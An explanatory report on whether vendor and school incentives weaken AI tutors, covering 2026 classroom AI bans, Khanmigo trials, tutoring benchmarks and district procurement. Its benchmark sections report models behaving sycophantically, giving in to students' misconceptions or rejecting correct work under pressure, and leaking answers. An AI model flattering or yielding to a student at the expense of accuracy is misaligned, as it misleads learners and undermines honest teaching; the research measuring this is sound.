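# Do the incentives of vendors and schools undermine well-aligned AI models in classrooms?

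## Who decides how an AI model behaves in a classroom

A general-purpose AI model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that can answer questions, explain ideas and write essays. Examples include OpenAI's GPT models, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. Students use these models directly, through chatbots, and also inside education products, such as a math tutor or writing coach that a separate organization has built around a model and supplied to a school. The company that trains the model is the developer. The organization that supplies the product is the vendor, and it decides much of how the model behaves with students.

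Researchers call a model aligned when it acts in the interest of the people it serves. For a tutoring model, that includes helping students learn, even when they just want to finish a worksheet. A developer could release a well-aligned model that still ends up in a product that serves students badly, if the vendor's revenue and the school's judgment of the product depend on something other than learning.

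### AI use and the restrictions of 2026

Students and teachers already use AI routinely. Schwartz and Diliberti (2026) surveyed middle school, high school and college students for the research organization RAND in *More Students Use AI for Homework*. The share using AI for homework help rose from 48 percent in May 2025 to 62 percent in December, according to the California School Boards Association's summary, *Students express mixed feelings on AI use for homework*. A survey of 1,017 teenagers published by Common Sense Media (2026), a nonprofit concerned with children and media, found that they used AI nearly as often to get direct answers as to brainstorm or check their work. *AI Use in Schools Growing, but District Policies Haven't Caught Up* (GovTech, 2026) reports that 85 percent of teachers used AI in the 2024–25 school year, though only about half had received any training or information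 about it from their school.

In the summer of 2026 several school authorities restricted generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images. Norway banned it in primary schools in June (Stan, 2026, *New York bans AI in primary school, three months after Norway did*). On September 2 New York City, the largest US school district, announced a one-year moratorium on student-facing generative AI for nearly 600,000 students, from its classes for two-year-olds through eighth grade. It has exceptions for students with disabilities, multilingual learners and career programs (New York City Mayor's Office, 2026, *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First*). Up to 50,000 high school students may join five pilots with tight limits on use, such as fifteen minutes a week for a reading program called Quill. Los Angeles, the second largest district, announced a one-year AI moratorium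 the same day, covering district devices and an estimated 378,000 students (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*). Seven states have passed laws on school devices and digital tools (Klein, 2026, *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use*).

It is hard to guess how long these restrictions will last. Both cities blocked ChatGPT in the winter of 2022–23 and softened their positions within the year, and Mills Rodrigo describes most US districts as far more permissive. Enforcement is also awkward because Google's Gemini can appear when a student searches on a school Chromebook, as Walker (2026) pointed out in *A growing movement wants AI out of schools*.

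New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, defended the moratorium by telling reporters that the purpose of AI companies "is to produce a profit," whether they make betting models or education tools, while the purpose of the schools is their students (quoted in Klein). He also said, according to the New York City Mayor's Office's transcript, that the only studies showing a benefit in elementary or middle school were sponsored by companies that stood to gain. Sal Khan, who runs one of the vendors, argued against bans in general in *Khanmigo's First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI*, saying that families with money will find tutoring anyway, so a ban takes the tool away from the students who have least. Neither argument settles whether the profit motive, or any other motive, changes how the software responds to a child's question. Following one product from end to end helps to answer that.

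### The chain from developer to student

Khan Academy is a US nonprofit known for free lessons and practice problems. In 2023 it launched Khanmigo, an AI tutor that appears alongside those problems. Khanmigo is a useful example because Khan Academy has no shareholders, so any pressure on the tutor's design must come from something other than demand for dividends.

Khan Academy's AI features use models from other companies. Its *Subprocessors Overview* lists Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft (for OpenAI's models) and OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many developers' models. Khan Academy pays these suppliers and chooses among them. Developers typically charge by the amount of text a model processes, so they earn about the same from a conversation of a given length whether or not the student learned anything.

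Khan Academy then configures the model by writing standing instructions, which the model reads before every conversation, and by setting the modes, filters and defaults. These choices can matter a great deal. The first Khanmigo waited for students to notice that they needed help and ask for it. By Khan's account, this version changed learning less than many people had hoped. The current version prompts students to explain how they got an answer. A vendor can make this kind of change without training a new model or getting approval from students or teachers.

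The school district signs the contract. A charter school's 2024 Khan Academy order form priced the student tutor at $60 for each of 400 eighth graders, plus $10 each for the underlying platform, a total of $28,000 before the teachers' licenses. Two years later, Oklahoma districts could buy the platform with its AI tools for $2 or $5 per student because local donors covered most of the cost, according to Khan Academy's *Oklahoma Districts Invited to Join a Reimagined, AI-Powered Learning Experience*. So the payer may be a taxpayer or a philanthropist who is not directly involved in the classroom.

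For the 2026–27 school year, Khan Academy told districts that a renewal contract reflects the license count, the subscription term and any updates, and that the subscription includes usage tracking. It did not list student results. Districts that do not renew in time lose their district-level features. A district bears some of the consequences if the tutor fails, because its test scores are public, but those scores arrive months later and also reflect everything else that happened that year. Districts also do much of the vetting alone, as Sequeira (2026) reported in *Schools spend big on AI, but struggle to know what's worth buying*.

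A district can also act as a deployer, meaning whoever gives students access to the model and sets how it behaves with them. Klein reported that New York is turning off the AI features in roughly 38 products on school devices and dropping any product whose AI features cannot be turned off.

Teachers decide when students open the tutor and for which task. Some products give them more control. In Brisk Teaching, one of New York's pilots, the teacher also picks the texts and sets the guardrails. Teachers seldom pay for a district product or choose the vendor, but they have to teach whatever the tutor failed to teach.

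Students seldom choose or pay for the product, but they bear most of the consequences. A seventh grader who spends a year getting answers out of an AI tutor starts eighth-grade algebra with gaps in their math. An adult who dislikes a product can cancel it, but about all a student can do is ignore it, as many do in the Khanmigo evidence below.

### What it would mean to undermine a model

In this report, a deployer undermines a model if it configures the model for its own benefit and students learn less than they would have under another configuration it could have chosen. Suppose a student stuck on 3/4 ÷ 1/2 types "just give me the answer." The deployer could have the model supply 3/2, praise the student and bring up the next problem, which improves the count of completed problems on the district's dashboard. It could instead have the same model ask how many halves fit into three quarters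 and hold back the answer until the student has tried. If the deployer chose quick answers for its own benefit and students learn less from them, it has undermined the model.

Keeping the model the same avoids blaming a vendor's settings for a weak model's failings. Switching to a cheaper model is also a deployer's choice, but comparing two models would not isolate the effect of the settings. Keeping the request the same avoids crediting a configuration for differences between the students who used it. The comparison is with a configuration chosen for learning, rather than with no AI, because a product could beat an ordinary worksheet and still teach much less than the same model could have taught.

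The definition is hard to apply because it depends on motive. Vendors rarely publish their reasons for a setting, and a setting may serve both the vendor and the student. A more practical test is to identify which setting would improve the results the deployer is paid for or judged on, and then check whether it reduces learning, though sometimes it will not. Configuration can also improve on the model the developer released, as Khan Academy tried to do when it told Khanmigo to coach.

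The suspicion about vendors and schools contains three separate claims:

- Deployers are rewarded for the wrong thing. The evidence for this lies in contracts, in purchasing habits and in what vendors choose to measure.
- Configuration can change what a well-aligned model does. Researchers can test this without a school, by giving the same model different instructions and comparing its replies.
- Real school products show the change, and students are worse off for it. This takes audits of products in use, plus measurements of learning.

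Claims about vendors' incentives, models in a laboratory, and real products need separate evidence, because proving one does little to prove the others. A vendor with bad incentives may not act on them, out of conviction or fear of bad press. A model that is easily made to behave badly in a laboratory may be used in a product whose vendor never tried to make it do so. The claim about real products is by far the hardest to establish, and it is the one that would justify a ban or a rewritten contract.

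### How to read the trials

The best evidence on learning comes from randomized trials, in which researchers randomly assign students, classes or schools to a product. Without random assignment, keener students or better-run schools tend to adopt new tools first, and their later success looks like an effect of the tool. Randomizing makes the groups similar on average at the start, so any later difference larger than chance would produce is due to the assignment. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), for instance, describes a trial of Gemini's Guided Learning mode with two groups, 12 schools and 1,763 students in Sierra Leone. Google was testing its own product, which is common among developers but relevant when interpreting the result.

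Researchers report effects on test scores in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely students' scores spread around the average. On a test with an SD of 100 points, an effect of 0.1 SD is 10 points. If scores follow the usual bell curve, that moves a student from the middle to about the 54th percentile. A randomly chosen student who had the program would outscore a randomly chosen student who didn't about 53 times in 100, compared with 50 if the program had no effect. That gain is small, but the program might still be worth buying at a few dollars a student.

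The intention-to-treat effect is the average effect on everyone assigned to a product, including those who never use it. Suppose a lottery assigns a tutor to 100 students. Fifty use it properly and gain 0.14 SD each, while the other 50 ignore it and gain nothing. The intention-to-treat effect is 0.07 SD. Researchers can calculate the 0.14 SD gain among users from this average if they assume that assignment alone had no effect on the students who ignored the tutor. They should not simply compare users with non-users, because the users would probably have done better anyway.

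Those invented numbers are close to a real case. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year randomized trial of Khan Academy with Khanmigo in remedial math sessions at 18 Tennessee middle schools. Assignment raised math achievement by about 0.06 to 0.08 SD over a school year, and the implied effect of a full year of active participation was 0.14 SD. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan wrote that Khan Academy had no part in designing or running the study and called 0.14 "the number I want to anchor on." That number is a legitimate estimate of what the product might do for students who take part all year. But a district pays for every license, including the unused ones, so the smaller figure better reflects what it got for its money.

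The trial is also an independent study with a positive result in middle schools, which is the kind of evidence Mamdani had not seen. But it is a weaker rebuttal than it seems. According to Stanford's summary of *One Click Away*, the gains resemble those from Khan Academy practice without AI, so the tutor itself may have added little. The trial also does not show whether configuration matters, because the tutor was always set to coach rather than give answers.

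### Two rival explanations

If students do badly with an AI product, the vendor's incentives are one possible cause, but at least two others don't involve anyone undermining the model.

One explanation is that students avoid even a good tutor. The Tennessee students messaged Khanmigo on only a third of their practice days, and in only 17 percent of the sessions with errors, when help would have been most useful. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat, an education news site, that the tool was ready for a keen student but that "most students don't use it that way." A vendor could configure a model entirely for learning and still get this result. This explanation is partly connected to incentives, though, because low usage gives a vendor facing renewals a reason to make the tutor more appealing. In its pitch to Oklahoma districts, Khan Academy conceded that some students "don't always feel excited to log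 in" and promised more motivation and celebration with the same rigor. A trial could show whether such a redesign helps learning or only raises the login count.

The other explanation is that the models were never good tutors. Developers train general-purpose models largely to be helpful to the person asking, and for most adults a helpful reply is one that gives the answer. If a model gives the answer 3/2 to anyone who asks, even before a vendor adds instructions, then a vendor that leaves the model unchanged has supplied a poor tutor but hasn't undermined the model. Distinguishing between the two explanations requires measuring how the models teach as their developers release them.

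## How general-purpose models behave as tutors before a vendor configures them

Developers train models partly on human preferences. People compare replies, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. A student with a worksheet on unit conversion probably prefers a reply that just gives the number, and the rater can't see what that student will be able to do next week. Kadir (2026) points out in *Auditable Release Control for Pedagogical Leakage in LLM Tutors* that rating finished replies for helpfulness doesn't teach a model when to ask a question, give a hint or hand over the solution.

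Good tutoring includes behavior that people tend to rate poorly. A tutor has to correct students who feel sure they are right, which Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, call "corrective friction." A tutor also has to hold back help while the student tries, offering questions and graduated hints, then withdrawing them as the student improves. Teachers call this scaffolding. *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (2026) cites reviews of feedback research in which about a third of interventions had no effect or a negative one. Praise, vague feedback and revealing the answer were among the harmful kinds.

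Still, a direct answer is sometimes the right one. *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (Neagu, Wong and colleagues, 2026) argues that a guiding question may help a student who is working through a difficulty but only frustrate one who has been stuck for hours. A tutor has to work out which kind of student it has, and a chat window gives it little evidence.

### Direct answers by default

Neagu and colleagues rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how much the tutor scaffolded in 9,490 tutoring chats from nine collections. In two collections, university students used chatbots that had no tutoring instructions. The 1,732 chats about programming coursework averaged 1.67, and the 82 about mathematics averaged 1.41. Three other collections came from chatbots instructed to guide students, and these averaged 2.43, 2.86 and 4.05. The 4.05 average came from Khan Academy chats chosen as examples of good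 use, so 2.43 and 2.86 make a fairer comparison.

The collections differ in subject, students and underlying model, so the gap is only a rough guide to the effect of instructions. The low scores for the uninstructed chatbots, which mostly gave explanations and answers, are more informative.

Researchers call it answer leakage when a tutor gives away a solution it was meant to help the student find. Leakage is harder to measure because the same words can be a leak in one lesson and good teaching in another. For 3/4 ÷ 1/2, "Flip the second fraction and multiply" belongs in a worked example but spoils an exercise meant to have the student discover the method. Kadir counts a reply as a leak if, without authorization, it reveals the answer, reveals the decisive calculation, or narrows the problem so far that the student has no key step left to work out.

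A simple formula appears in *EduGuard* (2026), which describes a programming tutor:

leakage rate = replies that leak ÷ requests for which only hints are allowed

If a teacher's policy allows only hints on 200 requests and the tutor gives away the solution on 30 of them, the leak rate is 15 percent. The calculation excludes requests where a full answer is allowed. To decide what counts as a leak, *EduGuard* uses instructors' labels and rules that flag, for example, complete runnable code.

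While developing a check to block leaks before students see them, Kadir had three AI judges review 599 unfiltered replies from Google's Gemini 3.5. At least two judges saw a leak in 181 replies (30 percent), and at least one saw a leak in 392 (65 percent). Because the rate depends so much on how many judges must agree, rates from studies with different rules can't sensibly be compared.

*Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes passive leakage, in which a model gives away the answer through its ordinary helpfulness, from adversarial leakage, in which a student pressures the tutor for it. A model could do well on one and badly on the other.

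### SafeTutors and the jump from 17.7 to 77.8 percent

In March 2026 a team led from Eindhoven published *SAFETUTORS* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026), a much broader catalogue of tutoring failures. It sorts the ways a tutor can harm learning into 11 categories and 48 narrower risks. The team generated 3,135 single questions and 2,820 conversations in mathematics, physics and chemistry, each designed to provoke a particular failure. In one conversation, a student asks for clarification of a word problem about the price of socks, then for a step-by-step explanation, and by the fifth message wants the tutor to solve the whole problem. Three AI judges voted on whether the tutor's replies were harmful.

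The results below are for GPT-5-mini in mathematics. It is a small OpenAI model and the only one tested that is not available to download.

| Category | What the tutor does | Harmful, single question (%) | Harmful, conversation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metacognitive | Judges the work before the student has checked it | 66 | 96 |
| Motivational | Makes getting the answer more attractive than learning | 34 | 94 |
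| Cognitive | Supplies reasoning the student should do | 50 | 92 |
| Reflective | Presents conclusions as beyond question | 47 | 92 |
| Behavioral | Does the assignment or enables shortcuts | 50 | 90 |
| Pedagogical relationship | Encourages dependence on the AI or attachment to it | 14 | 88 |
| Ethical integrity | Produces work a student could pass off as their own | 21 | 87 |
| Developmental | Pitches help above or below the student's level | 20 | 80 |
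| Instructional | Departs from the goal of the lesson | 21 | 80 |
| Epistemic | Makes claims without reasons or sources | 36 | 31 |
| Informational | Gives false or misleading information | 12 | 6 |

The best-known finding of Hazra and colleagues is that "pedagogical" harm, averaged across models, rose from 17.7 percent in single questions to 77.8 percent in conversations. These figures cover only the pedagogical relationship category, so they do not measure bad teaching in general. Averaged over all 11 categories, harm rose by about 6 percentage points in physics and chemistry and 11 in mathematics.

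Part of the jump may also come from how the judges counted. They marked a conversation as harmful if the tutor failed at any point in five to eight turns, each made up of one student message and one reply. A tutor that failed at random on a steady 17.7 percent of its replies would fail at least once in 62 percent of five-turn conversations and 79 percent of eight-turn ones. So tutors may not be getting worse as a conversation goes on, even though the failure rate rose from 17.7 to 77.8 percent. Still, few long conversations with a pushy student stay free of failures, and students can push for as long as they like.

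The very high rates in the table should also be discounted somewhat. An AI filter had removed the questions it considered harmless, so the rates describe questions that might tempt a model to respond harmfully, not ordinary homework. The conversation judges were also told to look for missing hints and a lack of open-ended questions, so a correct and courteous explanation could count as harmful.

Hazra and colleagues also used a more direct measure, whether a reply to a single question gave away the answer or a key step. The lowest rates were about 15 percent, and one model gave away the answer or a key step in 38 percent of its chemistry replies. A single DeepSeek model judged the replies and also rated, from 0 to 5, how much each tutor made the student do the reasoning. No tutor averaged more than 0.21 in any subject.

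Ten of the 11 models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and date from 2024 or earlier. They ranged from Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, with about 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), to Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with 72 billion. Size alone didn't help much. The largest Qwen2.5 did better than the 7-billion-parameter version on 17 of 33 combinations of subject and category, and worse on 14. The eleventh model, GPT-5-mini, dates from 2025, so the results can't be applied to the large commercial models of late 2026.

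### Agreeing with a student who is wrong

Sycophancy, in which a model agrees with or flatters the user at the expense of accuracy, is a different failure from leakage. A sycophantic tutor may withhold every answer and still leave a student more confident in a mistake. Kasneci and Kasneci built a benchmark for sycophancy in May 2026, using 360 misconceptions in six subjects. The student states a misconception, the tutor replies, and the student pushes back in one of three ways. The benchmark scores only the tutor's second reply. The last two columns give the share of these replies in which the tutor gave in.

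| Pressure | What the student does | GPT-5.2 (%) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reframing | Defends the error with advanced ideas that don't fit the lesson, such as relativity in basic mechanics | 7.7 | 17.9 |
| Authority | Says their notes or teacher support them | 16.8 | 15.3 |
| Face-saving | Asks the tutor not to say they are wrong | 18.1 | 8.9 |
| All three | | 14.2 | 14.0 |

The two models gave in about equally often overall, but that average hides differences in what they gave in to. GPT-5.2 gave in most when the student pleaded, and Claude when the student sounded sophisticated. Claude's rate was highest, at 27 percent, when a hesitant student used advanced vocabulary, so it wasn't simply yielding to confidence.

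The sycophancy measurements are unreliable. GPT-5.2 and Claude also served as judges, and GPT-5.2 found no sycophancy in its own replies, while Claude found it in 14.1 percent of them. Kasneci and Kasneci read all 530 replies on which the judges disagreed and called 520 of them sycophantic. They also checked 98 of the replies on which the judges had agreed, and changed 10 from a pass to a failure. If that held across the whole test, the true rate would be above 20 percent, though 98 is a small sample.

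Kasneci and Kasneci accept that softening a correction is often good teaching, because blunt feedback puts some students off, and they fail a reply only if it endorses the misconception or substantially blurs it. This rule is sensible but hard to apply, because a reply that gently corrects a student can use most of the same words as one that gently agrees with the mistake.

*TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, October 2026) tested 13 newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1, on 200 college engineering problems about the forces in a framework of bars. The models had no tutoring instructions. This time the student's work was right, but the student insisted it was wrong, saying that friends, the professor and the answer key all disagreed with it.

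Models sometimes rejected a student's correct solution to a problem they had already solved by themselves. Gemini 4 Argon did this 1.6 percent of the time, the older Gemini 3.1 Pro 25.5 percent, and GLM-5.3-Flash, an open-weight Chinese model, 50 percent. Being good at the subject did little to prevent such mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 95.5 percent of the problems but confirmed only 78 percent of the correct solutions under pressure.

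These results suggest that developers can largely fix this kind of sycophancy, and that some have. But Apostolakis and colleagues used one wording of the complaint, ran each model once, and never asked about correct work in a neutral tone, so some rejections may have been ordinary mistakes rather than sycophancy. They also graded only the verdict and the step the model identified as wrong, not its explanation. A model could get full marks and still solve every problem for students on request.

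Teaching reluctant students is harder for models than standing by a correct solution. *TutorCaseBench* (2026) turned published case studies of students who refuse work, withdraw or become upset into 923 dialogues, and asked 11 models what the tutor should do next. A reply passed if it used at least one approach that had worked in the original case. Claude Opus 4.7 did best at 55.8 percent, just ahead of GPT-5.5 at 54.7 percent. Claude passed 67 percent of the time when choosing the next thing to say and 43 percent when planning help over several weeks. The scoring is a little harsh, because a reply fails if its only good ideas are ones nobody tried in the original case.

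### What training for tutoring can change

If a general-purpose model tutors poorly by default, a developer could train it to teach. In an October 2026 survey of 88 studies of AI tutors, Adak and colleagues conclude that tutors built on these models can improve learning, depending on how they structure their help, whether students engage, and how and when researchers measure the result.

Training can make a tutor ask more guiding questions and give fewer direct answers. In *Beyond Direct Answering* (2026), training reduced the number of test questions on which the tutor leaked the answer from 9 of 30 to 4. But when training included an extra reward component meant to discourage direct answers, the tutor leaked on 7 questions and scaffolded less well. Although the test was tiny, it suggests that rewarding the intended behavior directly can backfire.

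According to Adak and colleagues, models that learn from examples of good tutoring pick up its form but don't learn how to weigh one educational goal against another. In one study they cite, training on tutoring dialogues also made a model less accurate and worse at reasoning.

The alternative is to reward results, but deciding what counts as a result is a problem. If the reward is the share of problems solved on the spot, the tutor learns to give away answers. If it is a simulated student's progress, the tutor learns to teach simulated students, who are often more attentive than real ones. Real learning would be the best reward, but it shows up weeks later and could have many causes. Adak and colleagues describe one encouraging case, a five-month high school deployment of a system trained to choose each student's next practice problem. Students who used it did better on an unassisted final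 exam than students given a fixed sequence, though choosing problems is only part of tutoring.

Few studies measure whether students learn. Of the 88, 77 assessed teaching quality in some way, 10 measured human learning, and one measured whether learning lasted or carried over to new material. Many of the others never set out to measure learning, so the low numbers don't mean those studies failed. But with so little evidence, a developer who trains a model to score better as a tutor usually has to guess whether students will learn more from it.

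Google has taken a different approach with LearnLM, its project to make models better at teaching. *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* (2026) describes LearnLM as training models to follow whatever teaching instructions they are given. According to Kadir, Google has built these abilities into Gemini since version 2.5. This helps a vendor that wants a patient tutor, but it also leaves the vendor to decide how the model teaches, because someone still has to write the instructions.

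### Harmless replies that teach nothing

In their safety work, developers usually look for toxic, illegal or dangerous content. Pedagogical safety is about how a reply affects learning, and a reply can pass every content check without helping the student learn. Hazra and colleagues give the example of a student who is solving 3x + 5 = 20 and asks whether x is 2. The tutor answers that x is 5 and gives a full, correct derivation, which leaves the student nothing to do. The table shows the same pattern for GPT-5-mini. In conversations about mathematics, it gave false or misleading information 6 percent of the time and did the student's reasoning 92 percent of the time.

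*CSTutorBench* (2026) found a similar split among 11 smaller models tutoring beginners in block-based programming, in which children snap commands together on a screen. Every model scored at least 94 percent on age-appropriate vocabulary, but overall tutoring scores ranged from 49 to 89 percent, so a school that checked only the language would have approved even the weakest tutors.

No study gives a single percentage for how much bad tutoring there would be if no vendor had a bad incentive, and the answer differs by type of failure. The strongest models rarely make errors, at least on problems with a definite answer. Some models rarely give in to a mistaken student and others often do, so a vendor could avoid much of this failure by choosing its model well. Models give direct answers by default, so even a well-intentioned vendor that gave a class an unconfigured model would probably be supplying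 a tool for finishing homework.

The premise that schools start with a well-aligned model is therefore only partly right. The default is mostly fine for an adult who wants an answer, but somebody has to change it for a student who needs practice. This makes a vendor's motives harder to detect, because a product that hands out answers may just be using the developer's default settings. A bad incentive could also do damage without anyone writing a bad instruction, because a vendor that earns more when students use its product more has little reason to pay for fixing a default that students like.

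## How schools buy AI products and what evidence they are shown

A school district could weaken that incentive by refusing to buy a tutor that hands out answers. To do that, it would have to find out how the tutor teaches, or what students learned from it, before signing a contract. Research suggests that schools base most purchasing decisions on other things.

US school districts have spent a lot on AI in total, but usually not much each. *Procurement in the Age of Platforms*, a paper for the April 2026 meeting of the American Educational Research Association, uses contract documents from more than 10,000 local education agencies, which are mostly school districts. It estimates that they spent over $2.04 billion on AI between 2018 and 2025, an average of $185,810 per agency. That is about $23,000 a year, well below the salary of someone qualified to evaluate the products. The total includes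 older kinds of AI software, since the period begins more than four years before ChatGPT's release.

### Needs, sales pitches and recommendations

Ideally a purchase starts with a need, but when a district describes its need vaguely, the vendor gets to define the problem. *Ed-Tech Vendors Often in Dark on District Needs, Study Shows* (Cavanagh, 2014) describes a Johns Hopkins University survey of nearly 300 district officials with some role in buying technology. Nearly all the districts assessed their needs in some way, but often informally and without telling vendors which learning problem they hoped to solve. Steven Ross, a co-author of the study, compared asking for a high school math program to asking for a car with four doors.

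In the Johns Hopkins study, two thirds of vendors were dissatisfied with the purchasing process, while between 60 and nearly 80 percent of district officials, depending on their job, were satisfied. This difference may explain why purchasing changes slowly. However, the study long predates AI tutors, and a trade association that included vendors helped commission and design it.

Some districts start with a more specific question that they can test a product against. Sumner County, Tennessee, began with middle school reading scores that had stopped rising, according to States Newsroom's *Schools spend billions on AI* (2026). The district wanted to know whether AI could give students immediate feedback and show teachers where students were struggling.

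Vendors often get in touch before a district has worked out any such question. For *The Ed Tech Email Flood* (Altavena, 2026), five superintendents shared the sales pitches they received by email on one day in March, which came to 90 messages from 79 companies. Heidi Sipe, who runs a district of 1,500 students in Oregon, also kept finding unrequested meetings with sales representatives on her calendar. Chris Ryan, a consultant who spent decades in ed tech sales, suspected that AI marketing software had sent the invitations, because his own had once sent one to a district employee by accident.

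Five inboxes are too few to show what is typical, and the emails may do more to waste time than to win sales. Sipe said that when she is looking for something, she won't find it in an unsolicited email.

Recommendations seem to matter more. Tech & Learning's *The State of School Purchasing Report (2026)* describes a survey of 2,277 education decision-makers, in which 72 percent trusted teachers and peers as a way to discover products, 69 percent trusted education publications and 56 percent trusted vendor outreach. The respondents came from the audiences of Tech & Learning and SmartBrief, which sell marketing to vendors, so the high figure for education publications is unsurprising. But the officials in the 2014 study also relied on peers. Gates Foundation's *Buying blind* lists peer referrals, vendor demonstrations, cost and brand recognition as the signals that drive purchases. That list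 is the starting assumption for research the foundation wants someone to carry out, so it adds little independent evidence.

A colleague in the next district can say whether a product worked with the school's login system and whether teachers kept using it, but usually not whether students learned more than they would have without it, because finding that out takes a comparison group. An AI tutor that pleases students and teachers therefore has an advantage, even if it pleases them by giving away answers.

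William Penuel and colleagues surveyed 733 school and district leaders for a peer-reviewed article in 2017. The leaders generally valued research, reported using it often and mostly came across it through their professional networks. Because they were describing their own habits, the survey can't show how often a study changed what they bought.

### Pilots, bids and contracts

Many districts try a product before committing to it. Sumner County tested Coursemojo, an AI literacy tool, for five days in one sixth-grade classroom, then in half of its sixth-grade classrooms, and kept it. Using half the classrooms creates a comparison group, but the comparison is fair only if the more enthusiastic teachers didn't all go first. Ross told Cavanagh that some districts treated a pilot as an informal demonstration, and that very few had groups of teachers test products under real conditions. Teachers'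 and students' reactions are likely to decide the outcome of a short pilot, because learning takes longer to measure.

Districts also check safety and privacy. States Newsroom reports that vendors usually have to sign a data agreement, complete a security questionnaire and pass a legal review. Allentown, Pennsylvania, requires vendors to agree that chat logs belong to the district and that they won't train models on student data. These checks protect students, but an AI tutor that solves every homework problem for students could pass all of them. Pennsylvania's education department also tells schools to assess whether an AI tool improves student performance.

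For a large purchase, a district typically publishes a request for proposals, which sets out what it wants and invites vendors to bid. The leading deal-breakers in Tech & Learning's survey give some idea of how bids fail:

| Deal-breaker | Share of respondents (%) |
|---|---|
| Subscription cost | 63 |
| Poor alignment with state standards | 47 |
| Complex implementation | 41 |
| Failure to integrate with current systems | 37 |

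Alignment with standards is the closest of these to learning, but it concerns only whether the material matches what the state expects students to learn. Cost ranks first, and 80 percent of respondents named funding as their biggest challenge. A vendor competing on price can save money by using a smaller model, and a buyer who never tests the tutoring may not notice.

The staff who know students best have a say in purchases. Respondents named building administrators (61 percent) and instructional staff (59 percent) as influences more often than superintendents (46 percent). Parents came last at 15 percent, and students weren't on the published list. These figures don't show whether teachers use their influence to ask about learning.

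Some districts and schools allow only short vendor contracts. EdWeek Market Brief's *School District Purchasing Priorities* (2026) includes a nationally representative survey of 140 district leaders and 89 school leaders from autumn 2025. Eleven percent said that new vendor contracts could last at most one year, 5 percent said two years and 34 percent said three to five. About half had no general limit. Only about 25 people gave the one-year answer, but EdWeek Market Brief expects more districts to set such limits as budgets tighten.

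A short contract lets a district drop a bad product sooner, but it also gives the vendor less time to show that students have learned anything. That evidence can be slow to arrive. In the Tennessee trial of Khan Academy with Khanmigo, the researchers registered state test scores as one of their two main outcomes, but *One Click Away*, released in August 2026, did not yet include them for either school year. A district deciding in spring whether to renew would probably not have that year's state scores, but it could see usage figures on the dashboard every day.

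### Renewals, unused licenses and free products

Low usage is common enough to worry both vendors and schools when licenses come up for renewal. LA School Report wrote in 2026 that students in one AI tutoring program averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in another, or 3 and 8 percent of the two 30-minute weekly sessions the program expected. The license in the Tennessee trial cost about $15 per student per year. At that price, if only one student in 20 used a product as recommended, the district would pay about $300 a year for each student who did.

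Instructure, which makes the learning platform Canvas, counted 3,001 digital tools available in the average district but only four in use by the average student or educator, according to States Newsroom. The data came from 12.6 million users. A district hasn't necessarily paid for every tool its users can access, so the gap doesn't show how many licenses are wasted.

A district that finds unused licenses can cancel them or try to get students to log in more. The vendor will prefer more logins, and so may the official who chose the product. More practice often helps students learn, so this isn't necessarily bad. But a district that bases renewals on logins gives the vendor the same reward whether students spend their time reasoning or collecting answers.

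Schools seem to favor products that colleagues recommend, that cost little, that pass a privacy review and that students then use. Nearly all the evidence for this comes from surveys and interviews, in which people may misremember their reasons or give ones that sound respectable. Contract records show what districts spent, but not why they chose one AI tutor over another.

Free products can avoid most of these steps. Districts generally have to invite bids only above a certain price, so a free tool may reach classrooms without anyone comparing it with an alternative. In November 2025, for example, OpenAI announced a version of ChatGPT that verified US schoolteachers could use free until June 2027. Schools may also choose a tool because it is convenient, as when Gemini is already on their Chromebooks. Free offers help schools that couldn't afford a paid product, but they also give developers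 a chance to get schools used to a product before anyone has to justify its price.

Bundling makes it harder to judge what an AI tutor is worth. The Tennessee license covered both Khan Academy's practice problems and its tutor, Khanmigo, which may have added little. A district could sensibly renew the license just for the practice problems, and the vendor would keep its income without improving the tutor.

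### Los Angeles and the AllHere chatbot

In June 2023 the Los Angeles school district signed a five-year contract worth up to $6.2 million for "Ed," a chatbot that the vendor, AllHere, had not yet built. Ed would answer questions about grades and assignments and direct each student to suitable work. Joanna Smith-Griffin, a former math teacher, had founded AllHere in 2016 to reduce absences through automated text messages, according to the AI Incident Database.

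The Los Angeles Unified School District told LAist that it had run a rigorous, competitive process for its chatbot, Ed, and had considered three firms (*Communities demand transparency after Ed, LAUSD’s AI chatbot, fails*). It said it needed a custom product because nothing suitable was on sale. No bidder could therefore show results from the finished product. James Wiley, of the market research firm ListEdTech, told LA School Report that he was surprised the district had chosen such a small and untested company.

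Journalists have also questioned how open the process was. Keierleber and Moore (2026), in *AllHere Set Meeting With LAUSD Leaders Months Before Landing $6.2M Chatbot Deal*, described a calendar invitation for senior district staff to meet AllHere's chief executive five months before the school board voted. The sender was a consultant for AllHere and a close friend of the superintendent, Alberto Carvalho. Keierleber and Moore could not confirm that the meeting took place. Carvalho has denied any role in choosing the company.

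At the launch in March 2024, Carvalho promised that Ed would "accelerate learning at a level never seen before" (Education Week, 2024). He said it would be available immediately to 55,000 students in 101 schools. The district later described a much smaller test with samples of students and parents at a few schools. *LAUSD shelves its hyped AI chatbot to help students* (Los Angeles Times, 2024) reported that the chatbot could answer only questions it recognized and might respond to others with "Ask your teacher."

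On June 14, less than three months after the launch, AllHere furloughed most of its staff and the district turned the chatbot off. The district had paid about $3 million. A district official said they had no inkling of trouble until that day.

Chris Whiteley, a former engineering director at AllHere, said he had warned the district about how the chatbot handled student data and never got a reply. He alleged that it shared students' personal information with other companies unnecessarily and sent seven out of eight requests through overseas servers. A district official said such conduct would break the contract. The contract's privacy terms could protect students only if someone checked whether AllHere was following them.

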